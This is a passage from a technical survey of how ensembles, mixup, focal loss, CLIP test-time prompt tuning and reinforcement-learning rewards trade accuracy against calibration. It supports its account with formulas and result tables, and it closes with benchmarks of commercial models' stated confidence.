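$$\max_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_k^{(m)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \max_k p_k^{(m)}.$$

When an ensemble averages its members' probabilities, its confidence is at most the average of their confidences, because each member gives the ensemble's predicted class no more probability than its own top class. Suppose three members give "yes" probabilities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3 on a yes/no question. The third member gives "no" 0.7, so the members' top probabilities average 0.77, but the ensemble's probability of "yes" is only 0.63. The two averages are equal only when the ensemble's predicted class is also a highest-probability class for every member.

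Wu and Gales (2021) showed in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* that if each member's mean confidence matches its accuracy, an ensemble that averages their predictions will be underconfident whenever it is more accurate than its members are on average. Suppose each member is right 80% of the time and has a mean confidence of 0.80. The ensemble's mean confidence is then at most 0.80, so if averaging raises its accuracy to 84%, it must be underconfident by at least 4 points on average. The proof covers averages over a whole dataset. The bound need not hold within a single confidence bin, because different members place different cases in the bin.

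For yes/no problems, Rahaman and Thiery derived how much confidence an ensemble loses. Let $p$ be the stated probability of "yes" and $o$ the outcome, 1 or 0. They define the score

$$D(p) = \mathbb{E}\left[(o-p)^2 - p(1-p)\right],$$

which is zero for a calibrated model and lower for a less confident model with the same Brier score. For an equally weighted average $\bar p$ of the members,

$$D(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} D(p^{(m)}) - \frac{2}{M}\sum_{m}\mathbb{E}\left[(p^{(m)}-\bar p)^2\right].$$

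The last term grows with the disagreement between members. If every member is calibrated and any two differ, $D(\bar p)$ is negative, so the ensemble cannot be calibrated. Disagreement also lets members correct each other's mistakes, so it makes the ensemble both more accurate and less confident.

Whether lower confidence helps depends on the ensemble members' calibration before averaging. Rahaman and Thiery trained ResNets on the full CIFAR-100 training set without mixup, and averaged their predictions both as trained and after temperature scaling.

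| | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks, as trained | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 |
| Ensemble of these | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.78 |
| Single networks, each temperature-scaled | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 |
| Ensemble of these | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.86 |

Averaging the overconfident networks improved everything. Averaging the calibrated ones gave the same gain in accuracy but raised ECE about sixfold. Even so, the underconfident ensemble had a better log loss than its members, because it separated cases so much better. (Fitting a single temperature after averaging avoids most of the problem.)

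Wu and Gales found the same underconfidence in ensembles of calibrated LeNets, DenseNets and ResNets on CIFAR-100. Without any recalibration, their LeNet ensemble had an ECE of 11.6%, compared with 1.6% to 3.2% for ensembles of the deeper networks. Guo and colleagues found that a single LeNet was fairly well calibrated, so the LeNets in the ensemble probably had little overconfidence for averaging to cancel.

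### Adding mixup to an ensemble

Mixup and ensembles each raise accuracy, and each can correct overconfidence, so using both looks like an obvious improvement. Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*, tested the combination on a Wide ResNet, a ResNet with more detectors per layer. They built three kinds of ensemble:

- deep ensembles of four separate networks
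- BatchEnsembles, whose four members share most of their weights and differ only in a small set of scaling factors
- Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network 20 times with different units switched off at random.

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, mixup raised accuracy and worsened ECE for all three kinds. The table gives the results for two of them, along with later tests on AugMix and ImageNet. AugMix distorts a training image in several ways and blends the results, but leaves the label unchanged. The last column shows a modified mixup that Wen and colleagues designed as a remedy.

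| Ensemble | Dataset | No mixup: accuracy, ECE | Mixup: accuracy, ECE | Class-adjusted mixup: accuracy, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchEnsemble | CIFAR-10 | 96.22%, 1.8% | 96.98%, 6.4% | 96.94%, 1.2% |
| BatchEnsemble | CIFAR-100 | 81.85%, 2.8% | 83.12%, 9.7% | 83.02%, 2.3% |
| Deep ensemble | CIFAR-10 | 96.66%, 0.78% | 97.11%, 6.15% | 96.95%, 1.92% |
| Deep ensemble | CIFAR-100 | 82.7%, 2.1% | 83.90%, 9.42% | 83.68%, 5.22% |
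| BatchEnsemble with AugMix | CIFAR-10 | 97.36%, 1.02% | 97.52%, 1.71% | 97.47%, 0.45% |
| BatchEnsemble with AugMix | CIFAR-100 | 83.57%, 2.96% | 83.77%, 4.19% | 83.74%, 2.35% |
| BatchEnsemble | ImageNet | 77.0%, 2.0% | 77.5%, 2.1% | 77.4%, 1.5% |

The size of the trade-off varies widely. Plain mixup raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.3 points on the CIFAR datasets and at least tripled ECE. Both effects were smaller when AugMix was already in use. On CIFAR-10, adding mixup to AugMix produced 16 more correct labels among 10,000 test images and raised ECE by 0.69 points. On ImageNet, mixup raised accuracy by half a point and barely worsened calibration.

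Wen and colleagues attribute the worse calibration to softened labels. In their reliability diagrams for CIFAR-100, only the models trained with mixup were underconfident, and a mixup ensemble was more underconfident than a single mixup network. Increasing label smoothing also worsened the ECE of all three kinds of ensemble, especially from $\alpha = 0.2$ upwards. AugMix ensembles, trained with unchanged labels, were not underconfident.

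The number of ensemble members also affects calibration. Rahaman and Thiery trained networks with mixup on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and measured an ECE of 7.3% for one network, 12.4% for an ensemble of four and 13.9% for an ensemble of fifteen. The Brier score improved from 0.464 to 0.432, so a team that checked only that score would have missed the worsening calibration.

Without softened labels, the harm to calibration from an ensemble is small and less certain. Stickland and Murray (2020), in *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration*, turned a single network into a BatchEnsemble on CIFAR-10. The error rate fell from 4.18% to 3.96%, which is 11 fewer mistakes on 5,000 validation images, while ECE rose from 1.25% to 1.57%. But a version of ECE that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, which gives large gaps more weight, fell slightly. On CIFAR-100, the single network was much worse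 calibrated, with an ECE of 6.9%, and the BatchEnsemble lowered both the error rate and ECE.

Stickland and Murray proposed distorting the training images by a different amount for each member of an ensemble. This generally improved calibration compared with using the same amount for every member, and had no clear effect on the error rate.

### Corrupted images

The results above are for test images that resemble the training images. Wen and colleagues also tested their ensembles on copies of the CIFAR test sets with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five strengths. On these corrupted images, mixup often improved both accuracy and calibration. For the BatchEnsemble on CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy from 54.1% to 59.3% and cut ECE from 19.1% to 8.8%. Networks become more overconfident as images differ more from the training images, and mixup partly offsets this by lowering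 confidence. A mixup ensemble that is underconfident on clean photographs may therefore be the safer choice for a camera that often gets dirty.

Combining ensembles with mixup or stochastic depth can worsen calibration, even when accuracy improves. When Wen and colleagues added mixup to ensembles that already used AugMix, ECE on corrupted images rose in three of four comparisons. Rahaman and Thiery trained networks with mixup on 1,000 images. On noisy images, their ensemble was five points more accurate than single networks, but its ECE was 15.1%, compared with 6.6% for single networks. Stickland and Murray tested stochastic depth, which skips random layers during training. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, it lowered a BatchEnsemble's error rate from 50.8% to 50.0% but raised its ECE from 19.9% to 24.7%.

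### Mixup for some classes only

A network can be overconfident on some classes and underconfident on others, so Wen and colleagues' remedy, class-adjusted mixup, applies mixup only to the overconfident ones. After each pass through the training data, the method compares accuracy with mean confidence for each class on held-out images to choose which classes get mixup in the next pass. On CIFAR-10, it applied mixup to difficult classes such as cats and dogs in more than 80% of the passes, and to easy ones such as cars and ships in fewer than 10%.

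In all five BatchEnsemble comparisons in the table, this version of mixup had higher accuracy and lower ECE than training without mixup. Its accuracy was at most 0.1 points below that of ordinary mixup, and it kept most of ordinary mixup's benefit on corrupted images. The conflict between accuracy and calibration in these ensembles therefore came largely from softening every label equally.

The remedy worked less well for deep ensembles, removing much of the harm but leaving ECE more than twice as high as without mixup. Wen and colleagues left the cause open, but noted that with AugMix and ordinary mixup the deep ensembles were worse calibrated than the BatchEnsembles (an ECE of 2.71% against 1.71% on CIFAR-10).

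### Focal loss

Mukhoti and colleagues tried to avoid the conflict by changing the loss instead of the labels. If $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the true class, log loss is $-\log p$, and focal loss is

$$-(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p,$$

where engineers choose $\gamma$. The extra factor shrinks the loss on examples that the network already handles well. What matters for training is how strongly each example pulls on the weights. For the last layer, the pull under focal loss equals the pull under log loss multiplied by

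$$g(p,\gamma) = (1-p)^{\gamma} - \gamma\,p\,(1-p)^{\gamma-1}\log p.$$

With $\gamma = 3$, this factor is 1.13 at $p = 0.2$, 0.38 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.004 at $p = 0.9$. An example with a probability of 0.9 therefore has almost no influence on training and does little to make the network's weights larger. If $\gamma$ is about 7 or higher, training stalls while the predictions are still ambiguous.

Mukhoti and colleagues isolated this effect by training a two-weight logistic regression with log loss and again with focal loss, on data in which they had flipped 10% of the labels. Both models learned the same decision boundary, but the weights grew much larger under log loss. Nearly all of the log-loss model's mistakes had a confidence above 0.9, while the focal-loss model's mistakes had far lower confidence.

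Focal loss can also harm calibration, because it is not a proper scoring rule. If the true probability of "yes" is 0.9, the expected focal loss with $\gamma = 3$ is lowest at a predicted probability of about 0.65. This shift towards 0.5 can offset the overconfidence of a large network, but it may make a network with little overconfidence underconfident.

Mukhoti and colleagues ran their main experiments on 11 combinations of network and dataset, using a version of the loss that sets $\gamma$ to 5 for examples with $p$ below 0.2 and to 3 for the rest. Before any recalibration, ECE was lower than with log loss in ten of the 11 cases, MCE was lower in nine, and the error rate was lower in six. The table shows three contrasting cases. The last, a network that judges whether film reviews are positive, used a fixed $\gamma$ of 3.

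| Case | Loss | Error | ECE | MCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | Log loss | 23.30% | 17.5% | 44.3% |
| | Focal | 23.22% | 4.5% | 16.1% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | Log loss | 3.86% | 3.2% | 48.2% |
| | Focal | 4.01% | 1.6% | 74.1% |
| Film reviews | Log loss | 12.85% | 7.4% | 71.1% |
| | Focal | 12.19% | 16.1% | 22.3% |

On CIFAR-100, focal loss made the network much better calibrated, both on average and in the worst bin, without lowering accuracy. On CIFAR-10, average calibration improved, but the worst bin got worse. Its gap between confidence and accuracy was 74%, so it can't have held more than about 2% of the images, or it alone would have pushed ECE above the measured 1.6%. A few dozen unusual images could produce such a result, but those may be the cases that worry a user in a high-risk setting.

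On the film reviews, the network made 12 fewer mistakes in 1,821 reviews. Its ECE more than doubled but its MCE fell, so the two measures support opposite conclusions about whether its calibration improved. Its best temperature was 0.5, which confirms that it was heavily underconfident.

Stopping training early was a worse solution. When Mukhoti and colleagues used expected calibration error (ECE) on validation data to decide when to stop training a network with log loss, its test ECE improved but its test error rose significantly.

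### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies suggest that softened labels can still cause miscalibration, although they may now improve accuracy less. In *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing*, Siedel, Gupta and colleagues (2025) added label smoothing to training that already used strongly distorted images. Accuracy rose by 0.1 points or less on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which is within the variation between runs. They did not measure calibration.

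Leaving labels unchanged when distorting training images, as AugMix does, can make a network overconfident. If a distortion hides most of the object, the network learns to be certain of a label that the image no longer supports. One response is to soften the label more when the distortion is stronger. In tests, this raised accuracy with a single type of distortion but not with many types combined.

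Like class-adjusted mixup, other recent methods treat training examples differently from one another. *FedLAS* (2026) adjusts label smoothing up or down for each example, on the grounds that a network in training is overconfident on some examples and underconfident on others. In training where most images have no labels, *CalibrateMix* (2025) selects which images to mix instead of pairing them at random. It reports lower ECE than random mixup or ordinary label smoothing, and often a lower error rate.

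*Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) is the most direct recent test of how mixup harms calibration. It confirms that stronger mixing can lead to much larger calibration errors. It reduces them by training the network against the worst case among data distributions close to the training data. For NoisyMix, one of three mixing methods in the study, this cut ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 20.8% to 7.8% and changed accuracy by only 0.25 points. ECE fell in all six comparisons on corrupted images, while accuracy rose in four and never changed by more than 1.5 points. Much of the miscalibration that came with mixing could therefore be removed with little loss of accuracy.

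## Does adapting a pretrained model trade calibration for accuracy?

Most of the networks discussed so far learned their task from labelled examples, but many engineers now adapt a large pretrained model to their task, sometimes without any labels. Adaptation usually raises accuracy but can undo the good calibration the model gained in pretraining. The effect is clearest in CLIP, a model that can classify images, and in language models that learn to reason by trial and error.

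### How CLIP classifies images

CLIP is a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on images and their captions. One network turns an image into a vector $v$, the other turns a text into a vector $t$, and training brought the vectors of matching pairs close together. To classify an image, a user writes one short text per class, such as "a photo of a cat", and CLIP compares each text with the image. All the vectors have length 1, so the product of $v$ with the text vector $t_k$ of class $k$ is the cosine of the angle between them. The logit of class $k$ is

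$$z_k = \frac{v \cdot t_k}{0.01},$$

and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities as usual. Because of the division by 0.01, small differences matter. If the cosine for "cat" is 0.01 higher than the one for "dog", "cat" gets 2.7 times the probability. Researchers call this zero-shot classification, since CLIP has not trained on labelled examples of the task. Its confidence is usually fairly close to its accuracy.

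### Tuning the prompt on a single image

The wording of the text (the prompt) affects accuracy, so engineers often replace "a photo of a" with adjustable vectors and tune those. Test-time prompt tuning (TPT), a method from 2022, does this separately for every test image and uses no labels. It creates 64 versions of the image, nearly all of them distorted, and computes CLIP's probabilities for each. It keeps the tenth of the versions with the most decisive predictions and averages their probabilities into $\bar p$. One gradient step then changes the prompt so as to lower the entropy of this average:

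$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar p_k \log \bar p_k$$

CLIP classifies the original image with the new prompt, and the prompt returns to its starting point before the next image arrives.

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely, so lowering it concentrates the probability on fewer classes. No label appears in the formula. If a gradient step acted directly on the logits, it would change logit $k$ in proportion to

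$$-\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k} = p_k\,(\log p_k + H).$$

This is positive for every class whose probability is above $e^{-H}$ and negative for every class below it. The most probable class is always above this threshold unless all classes are equally likely. With the probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 from the earlier example, $H$ is 0.83 and the threshold is 0.44. Only the most probable class gains, and it gains just as much if the true class is the second one. TPT changes the logits through the prompt, so the real changes don't match this pattern exactly, but they tend to go in the same direction.

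Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration*, compared the entropy of predictions before and after tuning. It fell almost as much for wrong predictions (0.44 on average) as for correct ones (0.50). On a dataset of textures, the tuned model's wrong predictions had a mean confidence of 0.61.

Tuning can still correct some labels, because the model may predict a different class for the clearest versions of an image than for the original, and the new prompt can change the original's prediction to match. This is unreliable, though. Choi and colleagues found that after tuning, the class predicted from the averaged versions still differed from the class predicted for the original image in 20.9% of cases.

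### A small gain and a large loss

Liang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Confidence Gap*, measured how tuning CLIP with a ViT-B/16 vision transformer affected accuracy and calibration on ImageNet and ten specialised image collections. Tuning raised average accuracy from 63.95% to 65.19%, or about 12 more correct labels per 1,000 images, but it also raised average ECE from 4.33% to 11.30%.

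The Brier score also got worse, rising from 0.142 to 0.164. These values are small enough to suggest that the score covers only the confidence in the predicted label. Unlike model B in the constructed example, the tuned CLIP did not gain enough separation to offset its miscalibration.

The effect on calibration varied between datasets. On photographs of aircraft, tuning lowered accuracy from 23.85% to 23.27% and tripled ECE. On Caltech101, a set of everyday objects that CLIP labels correctly 94% of the time, ECE fell from 5.91% to 4.36%, probably because the untuned model was underconfident. Calibration also worsened less for SigLIP, another vision-language model, whose average ECE rose from 5.10% to 7.24% while accuracy rose by 0.3 points.

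Since tuning changed accuracy so little, Liang and colleagues suspected that it had mainly inflated the model's confidence. They tested this by keeping the tuned model's labels but replacing its confidence on each image with the confidence CLIP had given its top class before tuning. ECE fell sharply, to less than that of C-TPT, a remedy described below. Most of the miscalibration therefore came from higher confidence rather than from changed labels. The swap is unsuitable for real use because, whenever tuning changes a label, the original confidence belongs to a different class.

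### Remedies that cost accuracy and remedies that keep it

Several remedies add a second term, called a regulariser, to the entropy objective. Researchers had noticed that prompts with low ECE tend to give text vectors that are spread far apart. C-TPT therefore rewards a large average distance between the class vectors and their mean $\mu$, and O-TPT pushes the class vectors towards right angles with one another:

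$$L_{\text{C-TPT}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert t_k - \mu\rVert, \qquad L_{\text{O-TPT}} = \lVert TT^\top - I\rVert^2$$

Here $T$ is the matrix whose rows are the class vectors, and $I$ is the identity matrix. A-TPT and SoC also spread the vectors apart, using different rules. Other methods do not change the tuning but adjust the logits afterwards. The table gives Liang and colleagues' results for both kinds of method on the 11 datasets and on four altered or harder versions of ImageNet, such as sketches and artistic renditions.

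| Method | 11 datasets: accuracy | ECE | ImageNet variants: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without tuning | 63.95% | 4.33% | 57.22% | 4.98% |
| TPT | 65.19% | 11.30% | 60.74% | 11.90% |
| C-TPT (regulariser) | 64.57% | 5.23% | 59.25% | 6.67% |
| O-TPT (regulariser) | 64.05% | 4.77% | 57.51% | 4.97% |
| A-TPT (regulariser) | 64.12% | 4.33% | 58.20% | 4.34% |
| SoC (regulariser) | 63.95% | 4.31% | 58.12% | 4.87% |
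| SaLS (rescaling) | 65.20% | 9.94% | 60.74% | 10.98% |
| CoTS (rescaling) | 65.19% | 4.28% | 60.74% | 5.30% |
| E-CoTS (rescaling and averaging) | 65.22% | 4.31% | 62.95% | 5.38% |

On the 11 datasets, C-TPT lost half of the accuracy gained from tuning, O-TPT and A-TPT lost about nine tenths, and SoC lost all of it. SoC requires extra computation for every image, yet its accuracy and ECE are almost identical to those of untuned CLIP.

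CoTS, Liang and colleagues' own method, keeps the whole gain. Ordinary temperature scaling needs labelled data, which a user with a single unlabelled image does not have, so CoTS uses the untuned model as its reference. It chooses the temperature $\tau$ that brings the tuned model's confidence closest to the untuned model's:

$$\tau^* = \arg\min_\tau \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{i\in\Omega}\left(\hat p_i^{\,\text{tuned}}(\tau) - \hat p_i^{\,\text{untuned}}\right)^2$$

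The sum runs over the set $\Omega$ of distorted versions on which the tuned model is most confident. Accuracy stays at 65.19%, as it would with any temperature, and ECE returns to its level before tuning. Finding the temperature adds about 0.05 seconds to the 0.2 seconds that TPT takes per image.

E-CoTS also averages the rescaled predictions for the distorted versions with those for the original image, which added two more points of accuracy on the ImageNet variants. The same averaging without rescaling gave nearly the same accuracy but an ECE of 13.36%.

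CoTS can be only about as well calibrated as the model it copies. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they mislead classifiers, CLIP with a ResNet-50 had an ECE of 21% before tuning and still had 18% with CoTS. Averaged over the 11 datasets, CoTS also had a slightly worse Brier score than untuned CLIP (0.144 against 0.142), although its labels were more accurate. Tuning seems to have made the confidences slightly worse at separating right predictions from wrong ones, and a single temperature per image was not enough to reverse that.

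### Changing the objective or the starting point

Choi and colleagues replaced the entropy objective itself. Let $p$ be the prediction for the original image and $p_{\text{aug}}$ the average over its distorted versions. Their method minimises

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{aug}} \,\Vert\, p) = \sum_k p_{\text{aug},k}\log\frac{p_{\text{aug},k}}{p_k},$$

which is zero when the two predictions agree, however uncertain they are. If the versions disagree with one another, their average is spread over several classes and the objective no longer demands a confident answer. Before averaging, the method also divides the logits of each version by a temperature of $10 - 9.9\,\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the confidence in that version. A version with a confidence of 0.5 gets a temperature of about 5, and only those above 0.91 become more confident.

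On ten datasets (the same 11 without ImageNet), this was more accurate and better calibrated than both TPT and untuned CLIP. Its accuracy was 65.71%, against 64.62% for TPT and 63.41% for CLIP, and its ECE was 3.65%, against 11.67% for TPT and 4.67% for CLIP. The entropy of wrong predictions now rose by 0.14 on average, while that of correct ones fell by 0.25. On the ImageNet variants, it was 0.3 points less accurate than TPT, but its ECE was 3.55%, against 11.99% for TPT.

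In *Improving Calibration in Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, Jang, Jeon and colleagues (2026) investigated why regularisers help. A regulariser such as C-TPT's depends only on the prompt and the class names, which are the same at the start of every image. Its initial gradient is therefore the same for every image, which amounts to moving the starting prompt by a fixed amount. Jang and colleagues show that this resembles a known technique for steering training towards flat regions, where small changes to the prompt barely change the loss. Prompts in flatter regions also had lower ECE in their experiments.

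They therefore prepared a flat starting prompt using only class names and random disturbances, and left TPT unchanged. Average accuracy on the ten datasets was 65.37% and ECE was 4.13%. Calibration improved broadly over TPT, but the accuracy gain came entirely from EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, where accuracy rose from 42.4% to 50.7%. On the other nine together, the method was 0.1 points less accurate than TPT.

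Engineers who have a few labelled images per class can tune the prompt on those instead. According to earlier research that Liang and colleagues review, this can also disturb calibration. CoOp, one such method, makes CLIP overconfident on classes absent from the tuning images, and a variant, KgCoOp, makes it underconfident on the classes that were present. When Liang and colleagues started TPT from a CoOp prompt, ECE on the 11 datasets was 17.46%, and CoTS reduced it to 5.61%.

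### Right-or-wrong rewards for language models

When a question has a definite right answer, a language model works much like a classifier, except that its answer can be any text it could write instead of one of a fixed set of classes. Its confidence can be either the probability it assigns to its answer or a number it writes when asked how likely the answer is to be right.

Pretraining minimises log loss, a proper score, on the next piece of text, which may explain why pretrained language models are often well calibrated. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plots GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after the post-training that turned it into an assistant. The pretrained model was well calibrated, and post-training made its calibration worse.

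*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found good calibration even in pretrained models with a billion parameters or fewer. It also compared three versions of Mistral-7B, a larger open model. The pretrained version and one fine-tuned with log loss on example conversations were better calibrated than a third, which was fine-tuned the same way and then trained on preferences between pairs of answers, using a loss that is not a proper score.

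Developers now teach models to reason by reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check. The model writes several attempts at each question. Each attempt gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. An answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected reward of $p$, whether the model states 20% confidence or 100%. Admitting ignorance gets 0, so even a wild guess has an expected reward at least as high.

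The reward also affects the probabilities the model assigns to its own answers. On a training question, the expected reward is highest when the model gives the right answer every time, so hedging between answers never increases it. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that the best policy under this reward is to put all the probability on a single correct response. (Spreading it over several correct responses would earn the same reward, so this is not the only optimal policy.) When they trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, its mean confidence on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 0.88 to above 0.98.

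### Rewarding honest confidence

A different reward can make honesty pay. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask the model to state a confidence $q$ with its answer and subtract the squared error of that confidence from the usual reward. With $c = 1$ for a right answer and $c = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2.$$

For an answer with a chance $p$ of being right, the expected squared error is $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, by the same algebra as for the Brier score. The expected reward is therefore

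$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

For any answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals the probability $p$ that the answer is right, and that reward is $p^2$. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.36 when the model states 60% confidence and 0.20 when it states 100%. For an answer with a 30% chance, stating 30% confidence gives an expected reward of 0.09.

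Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the squared error alone, a model could give an answer it knew to be wrong, state a confidence of 0 and receive no penalty, whereas an answer with an honest confidence of 60% would lose 0.24 on average. Replacing the squared error with log loss, another proper score, would also favor deliberately wrong answers, even with the reward for correctness. The honest 60% answer would then earn $0.6 - 0.67 = -0.07$ on average, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer. Damani and colleagues prove that calibration and accuracy are compatible for any proper score with bounded penalties, if the reward for a right answer is large enough.

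They tested the reward on Qwen2.5-7B, which they trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question requires facts from several paragraphs, and they removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would face questions it could not answer with certainty. The table also shows average results on six other question sets. Separation is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half.

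| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | Separation | Other sets: accuracy | ECE | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 53% | 0.54 | 53.3% | 40% | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 37% | 0.50 | 53.9% | 46% | 0.50 |
| Reward with squared error | 62.1% | 3% | 0.69 | 56.2% | 21% | 0.68 |

Training with the right-or-wrong reward lowered ECE on HotpotQA from 53% to 37%, but only because more of the model's answers were right. Its ECE equals its error rate both on HotpotQA and on the other question sets, where each is 46%, so its stated confidence must have been near 100% almost every time. Its separation of 0.50 is no better than chance.

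Adding the squared error removed nearly all the miscalibration on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. On the other question sets, the model was both more accurate and better calibrated, though its ECE of 21% was still high. Asking the model to analyse its own uncertainty helped little by comparison. With that instruction and the ordinary reward, ECE on HotpotQA was still 34%.

Results in mathematics were less favourable. The new reward cut ECE from 26% to 10% and left accuracy almost unchanged (72.7% against 72.9%), but accuracy on unrelated questions was 1.6 points lower than with the ordinary reward. A version first trained to imitate written examples of uncertainty analysis had the lowest ECE, but its accuracy on unrelated questions was 8.7 points lower.

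### When the two rewards conflict

Ma and colleagues tried Damani and colleagues' reward on Qwen3-8B and found a larger trade-off on some problems. The table shows averages over five sets of mathematics problems, using the confidence that the model states in words.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 46.4% | 43.5% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 57.4% | 37.2% |
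| Damani and colleagues' reward | 56.5% | 13.9% |
| Separate rewards for answer and confidence | 60.8% | 12.8% |

On the 2024 competition problems, accuracy was 32.8% with Damani and colleagues' reward and 40.0% with the ordinary reward, a difference of about two problems out of 30. The new reward gave higher accuracy on three of the five sets, and its average accuracy across all five was less than a percentage point lower. The ordinary-reward model's score also depends on how the researchers measured confidence. It was 60.4% when they used the model's own probabilities instead of asking it for a number.

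They attribute the conflict to individual training steps. When a model is overconfident but its more confident responses tend to be right, a step that raises accuracy also raises confidence, whereas a step that improves calibration has to lower it. The two goals then require opposite changes to the same weights. This is compatible with Damani and colleagues' theorem, which describes the best possible outcome but does not guarantee that training will reach it.

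Ma and colleagues therefore split each response into two parts and train them separately. The reward for a right answer changes only how the model produces the reasoning and the answer, and a second reward changes only how it produces the confidence that follows. The target for that confidence combines whether this particular answer was right with the share of right answers among eight attempts at the same question. That share, which is 0.625 if five of the eight are right, is much less noisy than a single 1 or 0. Without the split, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and ECE doubled to 25.8%, so the conflict is real in this model but largely avoidable.

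Later work also reports that accuracy and calibration can improve together. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to having the model write its confidence as text, because such confidence tends to collapse to a handful of values and can be trained only through a reward. Both accuracy and calibration improved when gradient descent could adjust the confidence directly. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) describes training a model on the gap between its predicted and actual success, and reports gains in both on single questions and on a multi-turn personal-assistant task.

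Another approach lets the model abstain. Suppose a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores $-t/(1-t)$. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above $t$. With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer scores −3, and a model that is 60% sure should abstain. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) proves that penalties tied to such a threshold can be used to build rewards that encourage both accuracy and calibration. It also describes rewards that encourage overconfidence or underconfidence, and in its experiments models tended to drift in the direction the reward encouraged.

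### Confidence in current commercial models

Tests of commercial models compare finished products, so they cannot show what a particular stage of training did. They do show that models' stated confidence is not yet dependable. In July 2026, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues tested 15 models in *ConfidenceBench* on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of them practically unanswerable. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate, at 82.7%, and tied with Claude Opus 4.6 for the best Brier score, 0.103. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score expected from guessing at random and stating 25% confidence every time.

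A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question was right only 70.5% of the time but had a Brier score of 0.105. Stating the same calibrated confidence for every question would give a score of 0.143 at Gemini's accuracy and 0.208 at the volunteer's. The volunteer's confidence was therefore more informative than Gemini's about which answers were right, which almost made up for the volunteer's lower accuracy.

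Calibration also did not track accuracy on mathematical proofs. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested models on filling gaps in proofs and found ECEs of 12% for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 13% for Claude Opus 4.5, although Claude Opus 4.5 was only 41% accurate. At the highest confidence level, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.8% for GPT-5.2 but 12% for Gemini 3.1. A user who accepted only the most confident answers would have been much safer with GPT-5.2 than with Gemini 3.1, despite their equal ECE.

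Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested newer models on reading charts and on 41 questions about financial documents. On the charts, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were both right 97.1% of the time, with mean stated confidences of 97.9% and 89.3% respectively. On the harder document questions, GPT-5.6 was right 82.9% of the time and Fable 5 89.4% when they received only the relevant documents. When those documents were mixed in with others, accuracy fell to 78.9% and 77.9%. Sánchez reports that the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. The sample is small, and Sánchez warns that some conclusions depend on how the grading program judged the answers. Still, a reviewer who accepted all of GPT-5.6's answers because of its chart results would have accepted a wrong answer to about one in six document questions, even when the model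 received only the relevant documents.

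## Are more accurate networks worse calibrated in general?

In 2017, experiments by Guo and colleagues suggested that networks were becoming more accurate but less well calibrated, and several later studies reported parts of this pattern. Researchers who have since surveyed many trained models disagree about whether it holds in general. The surveys make different comparisons, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

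Comparing families of models can give a different answer from comparing models within one family. A family is a group of networks with the same basic design and training method but different sizes. A new family may be more accurate and better calibrated than an old one, even if the largest member of each family is its worst calibrated. Applying temperature scaling to two models may also reverse which one has the higher ECE.

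### Differences between families

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) measured the accuracy and calibration of 180 image classifiers from 16 families. On ImageNet, three recent families were more accurate and better calibrated than AlexNet, a network from 2012, and the networks that Guo and colleagues had tested. They were vision transformers (ViT), MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolutions nor a transformer, and BiT, a group of ResNets pretrained on large labelled collections. CLIP was also well calibrated for its accuracy.

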